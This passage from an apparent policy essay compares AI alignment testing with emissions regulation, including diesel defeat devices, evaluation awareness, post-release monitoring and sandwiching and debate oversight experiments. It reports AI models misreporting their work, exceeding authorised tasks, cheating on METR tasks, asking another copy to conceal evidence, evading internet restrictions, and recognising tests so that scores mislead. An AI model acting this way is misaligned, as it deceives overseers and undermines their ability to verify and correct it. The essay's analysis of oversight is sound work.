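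The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions that people treated as a measure of alignment, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena. By comparison, math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. A developer could therefore raise its "alignment" score just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues called presenting this as progress on safety "safetywashing."

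Their result undermines Steinhardt's example, since Chatbot Arena is the ranking that developers compete over. It is weaker evidence against newer audits, because MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measured which answers people or AI judges preferred and were not designed to catch a model disabling its monitoring. A correlation with ability is also not always a fault, since a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But a rule based on such a score would also pass a capable model that had learned to deceive people more skillfully.

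*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) later found a similar pattern in newer tests. It covers 37 behaviors and reports a general factor, meaning that models that scored well on some behaviors tended to score well on most others. The main exception was self-preservation, which tended to go with a lower general score.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, asked models from several developers to answer messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. A judge model then counted bad replies. For the 11 models that also had a published Petri score, the two methods ranked 53 of 55 pairs in the same order. This is surprising because most of the WildChat conversations were brief and mundane, while Petri stages deception and sabotage. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary misbehavior may predict the dangerous kind,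 or that both scores may mostly reflect how good a model is in general. They do not claim to know which is right, but if the second is, Petri's overall ranking adds little information about high-stakes behavior.

Comparing two tests in this way cannot show whether either predicts behavior in real use. Williams and colleagues tested that directly. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user and had a newer model write the next reply. A grading model counted the misbehavior in those replies. After OpenAI released the newer model, the same grader counted misbehavior in real conversations with it.

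For categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For some categories, the researchers could also compare it with a published OpenAI evaluation, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports the results in system cards, the technical documents released with its models. On those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the published evaluation 54%, so a regulator relying on the published evaluation to tell whether a new model was better or worse would have done little better than chance.

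The simulation did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were closer than a no-change guess in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average error was no lower. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues blame differences between the simulation and the real product, which they say they have since addressed. An error this large would be hard to defend before a court like the one that sent back EPA's emissions forecast in 1973.

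The study has other limits that matter for a rule. OpenAI was checking its own method on its own data. It had updated the method after GPT-5.4 came out, although the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. The same grader did the counting before and after release, so if it misses some kind of deception both times, the forecast will still look accurate. A simulation of a million conversations would also probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

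The best forecasts need private conversations, which outsiders lack. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, and its forecasts missed the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A regulator could accept that error for a rough comparison of chatbots. But Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as misrepresenting what the model had completed.

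Better simulations may narrow this gap. Williams and colleagues gave a model access to the actual code and had it imitate the results of software commands in OpenAI employees' coding sessions. Another model, asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. This shows that a simulation can look real to one model, which is a necessary step, but it doesn't yet show that the forecasts for agents are accurate.

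Some scores can therefore predict behavior in use, at least for common problems in ordinary chat. There is much less evidence that Petri scores or audits that search for hidden objectives can do so. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that routine business data will not supply the missing evidence, because clicks, repeat visits and completed tasks show whether a product serves the company that deployed it, not whether claims about its alignment were true.

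### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after poor results in internal alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar."

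This case is good evidence that a proxy metric can determine whether a model is released. It also weakens the worry that alignment tests only measure ability. Digital Trends reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at completing complex tasks, so a test that measured only ability would have favored releasing it. OpenAI's test results weighed against release, and the company gave up a commercially valuable launch.

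A failure is also easier to act on than a pass. A model that misreports its work during a test has shown that it can do so, even if the test has other faults, but a clean result may mean only that the test missed something. According to Transformer, OpenAI admitted in the system card for the earlier GPT-6 Astra that it probably couldn't catch the model secretly holding back its abilities in tests.

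OpenAI acted under unusual pressure, which makes the case harder to generalize from. It had recently paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Asianet Newsable reports that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Florida's attorney general was also asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Without that pressure, the same test results might not have stopped a release.

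OpenAI also chose the tests and decided what counted as failure, and it could change either. In early September, it introduced a new suite of alignment evaluations with GPT-6 Astra and used the results to claim that the model was better aligned than its predecessor. By September 22, OpenAI (2026) had updated some of those evaluations and added new results to the system card. The changes may well have been improvements, but a carmaker cannot revise the Federal Test Procedure after its car goes on sale. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the same card did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run its evaluations. Their complaint was mostly about capability scores, which developers can raise by rerunning a test under different conditions and publishing the best result.

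GPT-6.2 Astra shows why this control matters. OpenAI released it in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI wrote in the system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved, had fallen short on honest reporting, among other areas. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much better in this respect, but without a published threshold an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both.

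A regulator could fix this by setting the test and the threshold before a developer sees its results. It could do this soon for common problems in chat, where forecasts have had some success. It would have more trouble with the behavior that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, which was working beyond an authorized task and misreporting the result. These are problems of agents, for which forecasts are weakest.

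## Tests that the tested party can recognize

If a regulator fixes a test and a threshold in advance, a developer can't change them after a bad result, but it also learns exactly what its product has to pass. Makers of diesel engines took advantage of this twice, selling engines that ran cleanly in the government's test and polluted much more on the road. Both cases cast doubt on the first premise of the argument against an AI mandate, since for years EPA could not tell that these engines missed the target. The same problem could arise with AI, because a model may learn to recognize a test without anyone programming it to.

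### Truck engines in the 1990s

EPA's test for heavy trucks ran only the engine, removed from the truck, through a fixed laboratory cycle. Engine makers programmed the onboard computer to keep emissions low during this cycle. During long highway driving, the computer switched to settings that saved fuel and made the engine more responsive but produced more nitrogen oxides. EPA called this a defeat device, meaning hardware or software that reduces emissions control outside test conditions. EPA counted 1.3 million such engines from seven companies and said they emitted up to three times the normal level of nitrogen oxides.

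Coglianese and Nash put the extra pollution at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides and cite an estimate that it equaled the output of 65 million more cars. It may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. In October 1998 the companies agreed to pay $83 million in penalties, a record at the time. The penalties and their other commitments would cost them more than $1 billion in total, according to EPA's *Cummins Engine Company Diesel Engine Clean Air Act Settlement*.

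EPA's administrator, Carol Browner, said the companies had programmed the engine so that it "knew when it was being tested," as Transport Topics' *EPA Fines Engine Makers* reported. The companies denied breaking the law and claimed that EPA had known about the practice, according to Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'*. They settled, so no court decided who was right. If the companies were right, EPA had tolerated a test that was too narrow rather than been fooled by one, though the trucks polluted just as much in either case.

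### Limits that apply on the road

The settlement introduced "not-to-exceed" limits, which EPA later extended to all new heavy-duty diesel engines from model year 2007. EPA's *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2005) explains that emissions must stay below a multiple of the laboratory limit, generally 1.25 or 1.5, anywhere within a defined range of engine speeds, loads, temperatures, altitudes and humidity. Because the limits apply throughout that range, there is no set driving schedule for a computer to recognize.

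EPA also required manufacturers to check trucks in ordinary service:

1. Each year EPA picks up to about a quarter of a manufacturer's engine types.
2. The manufacturer finds five to ten trucks with that engine and fits each with a portable instrument that measures its exhaust.
3. The usual driver takes the truck on its usual route with a normal load.
4. If the first five trucks pass, or five of the first six, testing stops for the year. Otherwise the manufacturer tests ten, and eight have to pass.
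5. If fewer pass, EPA decides whether to order more tests, seek a remedy or take no action.

No two of these trips are the same, so the procedure could not produce the identical results that Judge Peck required of the airbag test. EPA gave up some repeatability to cover more kinds of driving, and allowed a margin for errors in the portable instruments. It could do this and still measure the same quantity as in the laboratory, grams of nitrogen oxides.

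Even after these changes, Cummins, one of the seven companies, agreed to pay $1.675 billion over claims that some of its newer engines had defeat devices, according to Local News Matters. The road-testing program left out passenger cars.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that turned emissions controls fully on only during a test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software detected the test from readings such as speed and steering wheel position, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

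The scheme lasted nearly seven years, even though EPA had two programs for checking cars after they left the factory. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, reports that neither indicated a problem. Carmakers ran one program. In the other, EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory, where the software could recognize the test. EPA had reason to look for defeat devices, because it had been finding them since 1973, when Volkswagen was one of the first companies it accused.

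The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted the tests that exposed Volkswagen's fraud to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low emissions. It hoped that cars sold under the stricter American limits would prove this. CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University center that did the tests, gives this as the purpose of the study. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) list an award of only about $69,387 for the work.

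Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on five routes in California. They also had the Volkswagens tested on rollers in a state laboratory. The results for nitrogen oxides were:

| Car | Laboratory result | Road result |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
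| Second Volkswagen | less than 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | not tested | at or below the limit, except about 10 times on a hilly rural route |

The first car emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. Differences in driving could not plausibly explain a gap that large. Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, said that a difference of three to four times over a trip would not have surprised him (WVU Today, *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges*, 2017). The engines were also warm during the road tests, which should have lowered their emissions. The team had used the same portable equipment in the laboratory, so a faulty instrument was an unlikely explanation.

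A high reading does not prove cheating. The BMW exceeded the limit by a wide margin on one route, but nobody had accused BMW of using a defeat device when Yacobucci wrote. The road data established a discrepancy that Volkswagen had to explain. The company first blamed a software problem and recalled cars to fix it. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, engineers admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, after EPA and California regulators demanded an explanation. The study had come out almost 16 months earlier.

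Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, along with civil penalties and customer settlements. EPA announced a week after its first violation notice that it would screen for defeat devices from then on. According to Resources, the agency also added several tests to its certification procedure.

ICCT (2014) combined road data on 15 modern diesel cars, most of them supplied by members of a European working group that was already planning road tests. Europe later adopted road testing but began with generous limits. Many European cars could not meet the laboratory limit in real driving, so regulators let them exceed it on the road by 110% from September 2017 and by 50% from 2020.

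### Designing for the test without cheating

A company can exploit a test without recognizing when it is under way. In The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese cites the early air bags that killed children. Unlike Volkswagen, the manufacturers had not concealed anything, but they had designed the air bags around the average-man dummy in the required test.

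In European fuel economy tests, the same problem developed gradually. According to Resources, the ICCT found that real carbon dioxide emissions exceeded the official figures by about 8% in 2001 and 40% in 2014. It attributed the growing gap to manufacturers' use of flexibility in the test procedure. A ban on defeat devices would not have helped in either case.

### Two readings of the diesel cases

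The diesel cases can suggest that the standard for tests in the argument against an AI mandate is too high. Companies exploited a weakness in EPA's tests for years, but the rules still made cars much cleaner. Road measurements are better evidence of this than a lower legal limit, which cannot prove it on its own because Volkswagen's cars appeared to meet the limit too. In real driving, all three cars in the West Virginia study emitted carbon monoxide well below the legal limit, including the two that far exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides.

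Even on its worst route, the worst Volkswagen emitted less nitrogen oxide than a car without controls. It emitted about 2.4 grams per mile, against a limit of about 0.07, while a car without controls emitted 3.5 in EPA's test around 1970. The comparison is rough because the fuels and driving conditions differ, and the Volkswagen would still have failed the 1981 limit of 1.0. But diesels were a small share of American cars, so Volkswagen's fraud could not undo the improvement in gasoline cars.

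The other reading is that the rules worked in the end only because someone could measure the same pollutant outside the laboratory. Volkswagen's software defeated the official test, but a portable instrument could still measure the gas. Without that instrument, EPA might have kept believing that Volkswagen had found a cheap way to clean up diesel exhaust. Honest competitors would have lost sales to a car whose performance depended on breaking the law.

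The second reading explains enforcement better, though the first is right that a flawed test can do a lot of good. EPA could rely on an imperfect test as long as it had some way to discover that the test was wrong. The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Regulators could tell whether a car met the target when they looked in the right place, but for several years they did not look there.

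Portable instruments were partly a product of regulation. In *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software*, Kappanna (2015), who also worked on the study that exposed Volkswagen, credits the road limits that followed the truck settlement with increasing research on these instruments. The companies in the settlement had paid West Virginia University to propose a mobile measuring system. A government that wants an independent check on AI could also pay to develop one, or make AI developers pay, before it knows exactly what the check will find.

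### Models that recognize tests

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2026, the legal scholars Urs Gasser and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, with Fabienne Marco, compare AI evaluation with the Volkswagen case. They warn that a developer could deliberately build a model that behaves differently under test. They see a deeper risk that a model can adapt to a test with no human directing it.

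They overstate how quickly models adapt when they write that it happens while evaluators are testing them. A finished model does not normally change because someone tests it. It adapts during training, for example when a developer rewards good behavior in artificial scenarios that resemble the later test. But their basic claim is plausible, and it would make a ban on defeat devices less useful. Volkswagen's engineers knew what they had installed, whereas if a model learns on its own to behave better in tests, there may be no guilty engineer and no document that shows what happened. A law could make the developer responsible for any large gap between test results and real use, whatever the cause, but an inspector would still have to measure the gap.

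Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, reported that the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar rise at Anthropic, where the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test went from 20% to 80% over its training. It also cites a finding that OpenAI's o3, during training meant only to improve its abilities, began to reason about how its graders worked. That finding supports the claim that models can develop evaluation awareness without being taught it.

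To see whether models can recognize tests, Li and colleagues collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 records of real use, then asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each commercial family the newest model did best.

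These scores may overstate or understate how well models recognize an ordinary test. Li and colleagues asked the models to consider whether they were being tested, which a model might not do unprompted. The style of whichever AI had written the real conversations also affected the models' answers, accounting for about 11% of the variation. But some tests are easier to recognize than average. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores reached 0.95 for tasks that models carried out as agents.

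### How much recognition could distort a test

Suppose a model misbehaves at a fixed rate when it thinks it is in real use and never misbehaves when it suspects a test. Let d be the share of tests it recognizes and f the share of real conversations it mistakes for tests. It misbehaves only when it has no suspicion, so:

real rate ÷ test rate = (1 − f) / (1 − d)

| Tests recognized (d) | Real conversations mistaken for tests (f) | Real rate compared with test rate |
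|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 2.3 times |
| 80% | 20% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10% | 9 times |
| 97% | 3% | 32 times |

If a model's scores for tests and real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, the lowest score that Li and colleagues found corresponds roughly to the first row and the highest to the second. The earlier result for agents falls between the second and third rows. A model would have to recognize tests much more reliably to produce a gap like that of the worst Volkswagen. A regulator could allow for a twofold to fourfold error by setting a stricter threshold, but only if it knew the size of the error, and each new generation of models has so far been better at recognizing tests.

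The calculation assumes that a model will exploit any test it suspects. Most models probably do not, since a model can recognize a test without being inclined to exploit it. Still, recognition affects behavior in at least some models. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with recognizing a test, and the models' safety-related behavior changed.

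A test can also make a model look worse than it is. The model may take a reckless action because it has worked out that the situation is a simulation and nobody can get hurt. Volkswagen's software always made the car look cleaner, so a regulator knew the direction of the error, but an AI regulator might not.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

A test result can also become hard to interpret when a model finds a way around the task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had this problem in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

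GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In some tasks it looked for information about the hidden answers instead of doing the work. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
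| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. A regulator could set the scoring rule in advance, much as the Coast Guard decided which organisms in ballast water counted as alive. That would produce a single number, but evaluators still wouldn't know whether the model could have done the tasks honestly. The rule would also work only for cheating that the evaluators noticed.

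METR based its main safety conclusion on other evidence. It did not believe the model could fully automate AI research, because OpenAI had shared further test results and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR said they did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

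The test measured ability, not alignment, but METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported incidents in which the model cheated or hid what it had done. If the company could catch those, it might also catch something worse. METR said it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Carmakers don't face this difficulty with exhaust, because a car is cleaner if a portable instrument measures less gas in every kind of driving.

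### Monitoring models in real use

The on-road instrument measured the regulated pollutant without Volkswagen's help, while the car ran as it would for a customer. Monitoring an AI model after release comes closest to meeting the last of these conditions, normal use, because the model is doing real work for users and there is no test for it to recognize.

METR's report gives some evidence that this works. It credits OpenAI's extensive monitoring of models inside the company with uncovering relevant incidents, and notes that OpenAI avoided training the model against its written reasoning, which could have taught it to hide its intentions. OpenAI's staff were using these models before release, so monitoring can sometimes find a problem before the public gets the product.

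According to Gasser and colleagues, a NIST report of March 2026 found that developers and evaluators put much more effort into testing systems before release than into monitoring them afterward, and that monitoring lacked established methods and even common terms. Gasser and colleagues want evaluators to check regularly whether a test still predicts real behavior, and to retire it if nobody can show that it does. That is sensible, but it requires data from real use, which are scarce.

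Monitoring also lacks the independence of the West Virginia study. Anyone with a car and a portable instrument could measure a Volkswagen's exhaust. A researcher can buy access to an AI model and record what it does, but only the developer has a full record of what it does for everyone else. The monitor still has to recognize deception, too. METR's report describes GPT-5.6 Sol trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior, which suggests that a monitor may face active attempts to mislead it.

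### Tests built from real use

A test can also use real requests so that it looks like ordinary work. Williams and colleagues replayed the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations with new models. The models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they did in real use, and much less often than in OpenAI's traditional evaluations. An audit of the simulated conversations would also have found the "calculator hacking" problem in GPT-5.1 before its release, although this conclusion is retrospective.

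The later forecast of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues separated errors caused by using old conversations from errors caused by an unrealistic simulation. With a perfectly realistic simulation, their largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Old conversations were therefore a reasonable substitute for new ones, and most of the error came from imitating the product and its tools. Engineers may be able to make the simulation more realistic, but this will be harder for agents that work with live websites and other people's systems.

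*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute collected records of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and checked whether models could tell these records from its own test scenarios. The paper separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an artificial environment. If an unusual task also makes a model suspicious in real use, the test may still predict its behavior. Suspicion caused by something that appears only in tests, such as a fake file system, is a more serious problem.

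Developers have begun to publish similar comparisons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the Beam model mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety evaluations as in real use. The exception was a set of attempts to get around its safeguards, where the developer expected suspicion and thought it might even be helpful. This result is encouraging, but it counts only what the model wrote. Li and colleagues call such counts a lower bound, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. The developer also did the counting itself, using another AI model as the judge.

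Tests built from real use are the closest available check to EPA's road tests for trucks. A regulator could define the misbehavior in advance, as EPA defined the pollutant and the limit, and draw new conversations for each test so that a developer could not prepare for particular ones. The regulator would need access to recent conversations, a way to protect users' privacy, and a reliable grader. No reliable grader exists yet for subtle deception.

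### Reading a model's internal states

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models whose weights anyone can download. For each model, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell test prompts from real ones using only this activity. At the best layer of each model, the classifier scored above 0.7 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The activity therefore carried some information about whether a prompt was a test, even if that information did not appear in the model's output.

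A classifier scoring just above 0.7 would be too unreliable to decide whether a particular result is valid. It may also have picked up differences in style or subject unrelated to being tested. More importantly, the score measures whether a model can distinguish a test, not whether the model behaves well. If EPA had found the Volkswagen code that detected laboratory tests, it would have known to distrust the laboratory result, but it would still have had to measure the exhaust on the road.

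Researchers may be able to suppress a model's recognition of a test, then see whether the model behaves differently. The experiments that Li and colleagues cite suggest this can work. But changing a model's internal activity may have other effects, so the altered model is not quite the product that customers use. In AuditBench, a method that altered internal activity did worse than ordinary chat at finding planted flaws.

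A regulator would also need access to the model's internals, which most leading developers keep secret, so the developer would have to cooperate or the law would have to compel it. The West Virginia researchers did not need Volkswagen's permission to put an instrument on a Jetta's tailpipe.

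## The reply from sandwiching experiments

The fourth step of the argument against a mandate is that a regulator could require a method such as debate, but nobody could know whether it helps. Some researchers reply that experiments can show whether it does. They ask people who cannot do a task themselves to supervise a model that is better at it, then compare the result with what experts would have achieved, which serves as the ground truth.

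If an oversight method reliably helped non-experts get results close to those of experts, a government could require the method, as it does seat belts, even if no one could measure a model's alignment directly.

### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed the experiment in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She called it "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Her example was GPT-3, then a leading language model. It had been trained on so much medical text that it could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to imitate a random internet user instead. Cotra wanted to know how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had.

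In a sandwiching experiment, researchers first train a model with demonstrations and feedback from experts. They then try to train a model that performs as well using only people who lack the experts' skills. For example, people who cannot program might train a model to write code, or people who barely know French might train one to translate it. They could use other models to explain technical terms, split a problem among many workers, or ask the model to justify its answers in simpler language. Cotra agreed with a commenter that this second stage should completely exclude the experts and any data from them.

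Another commenter thought the problem was old and mostly unsolved. A business owner who doesn't know the law and a lawyer who doesn't know the business usually write a worse contract together than an owner who also knew the law would write alone. That is a good reason to expect modest results, but not an objection to running the experiment, which can show either that a method works or that it fails.

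### The first experiment

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues described the procedure in more detail as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work with the model until they are convinced it performs well. Experts then compare it with a model trained under their own supervision. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight method and run the inner loop again, until they can judge whether methods of that type work, how often they fail and how harmful the failures are. They aim for a method that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, because on harder tasks no expert will be available to correct mistakes.

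Their own experiment was simpler. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and questions with known answers took the place of the experts. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often require specialized knowledge, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. Reading one of these stories normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes.

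A data-labeling company supplied five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. The percentages of correct answers were:

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
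| People with the model, voting as a group | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did much better than either the model alone or they themselves did without it. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic. Some asked about each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation between questions, which exposed inconsistencies in the model's answers.

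The results cover only four of the five people in each group, because Bowman and colleagues left out one person per task who did far better than the others without help, scoring 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. This was reasonable, since a sandwiching experiment needs people who are worse at the task than the model, but it also made it harder to see cases where the model did not help. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, which overseers of a more capable model would never get.

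The participants were also overconfident. When the group's combined confidence in an MMLU answer was 99%, the highest the scale allowed, the answer was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues concluded that simple chat was not good enough for high-stakes oversight.

### Why the model helped

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the data and offered a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. They were less likely to answer correctly when they had exchanged more than one message with the model, but longer conversations may have been about harder questions, so this pattern alone does not settle the matter.

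A rough calculation makes the explanation more plausible. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so a person who scores 57.2% alone might know about 43% of the answers and guess a quarter of the others correctly. If that person copied the model's answers to the other questions, and the model was right 57.2% of the time, the combined score would be about 76%. The actual score was 75.4%. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives about 72%, and people scored 76.8%. They may have done some checking, since they could ask the model for a quotation and look for it in the story. The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the model does as well on the questions they don't know as on the rest.

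Copying works only while people have knowledge that the model lacks. As models gain knowledge, this advantage shrinks, and overseers have to judge a model's claims on their merits.

Recchia and colleagues tested that skill in two studies, using two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions before and after talking to a model. The model had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's original answers.

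Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the overall benefit was not significant. They did better specifically when the model's original answer was wrong, which is when oversight matters most. This finding is exploratory and needs a new experiment to confirm it.

The second study gave people more time and better pay. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again correct 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Ten other people who had no AI help averaged 73%.

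Online research made the freelancers more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. A $15 bonus for almost every correct answer, introduced for the later participants, did not prevent it. The list was a weak aid, since experts judged only about 40% of its suggestions likely to be useful. The study therefore provides little evidence about better methods, but it shows that careful, paid people can check an AI's answer for 20 minutes without improving its accuracy.

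### Performance gap recovered

Weak-to-strong experiments put a weaker model in the non-experts' place and measure how much of the strong model's ability survives training on the weaker one's mistakes. The usual score is:

Performance gap recovered = (trained result − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

The strong ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it is trained on correct labels. Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the strong model trained on its labels gets 72%, and the same model trained on correct labels gets 80%. The score is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.6. A score of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it matches the strong ceiling.

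A regulator could write a threshold of 0.9 into a rule, but students that meet it can have very different error rates. A student that improves from 60% to 78% when the ceiling is 80% scores 0.9 and still gets 22 answers in 100 wrong. A student that improves from 90% to 99% when the ceiling is 100% also scores 0.9 but gets only one in 100 wrong.

The score is also very sensitive to sampling error when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. With 500 test questions, a result of 72% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the true score in the example above could be anywhere between about 0.4 and 0.8. If the gap were only 5 points, the margin of error would cover more than the whole scale from 0 to 1.

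In 2026 Anthropic used the score to test whether AI could do alignment research. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising known methods. They used a model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to teach one with 4 billion, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Copies of Claude then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 0.97, for about $18,000.

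The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did this work with a shared forum and an evaluation server, and that the gain vanished in production. gentic.news' *Anthropic's Claude AARs Hit 0.97* adds that the winning method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to a Claude Sonnet model that customers use, though that test could have missed a small improvement. A rule that approved methods by their scores on small models would still have approved this one, which had a near-perfect score.

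### Debate and the agent score difference

Early debate experiments measured how often a judge chose the right answer. They usually compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. As Recchia and colleagues recount, Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 both found that debate led to more accurate judgments. Khan's team also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate, whereas more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

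These results show that debate can help, but the comparison was easy to win. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that it compares judges who hear both sides with judges who, half the time, hear only the wrong side. A harder comparison is "open consultancy", in which the model argues for whichever answer it prefers. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues tried this with weak AI models as judges. Debates in which one model argued for its preferred answer had no consistent advantage over open consultancy in overall accuracy, though they did help when that model was wrong. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

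Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time on their sample of math problems, so a judge who always believed it would have been over 90% accurate while providing no oversight. A rule that set a minimum accuracy for judges could therefore reward developers for using judges who approve everything.

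Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much more a model gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

Agent score difference = log(p for the true answer) − log(p for the false answer)

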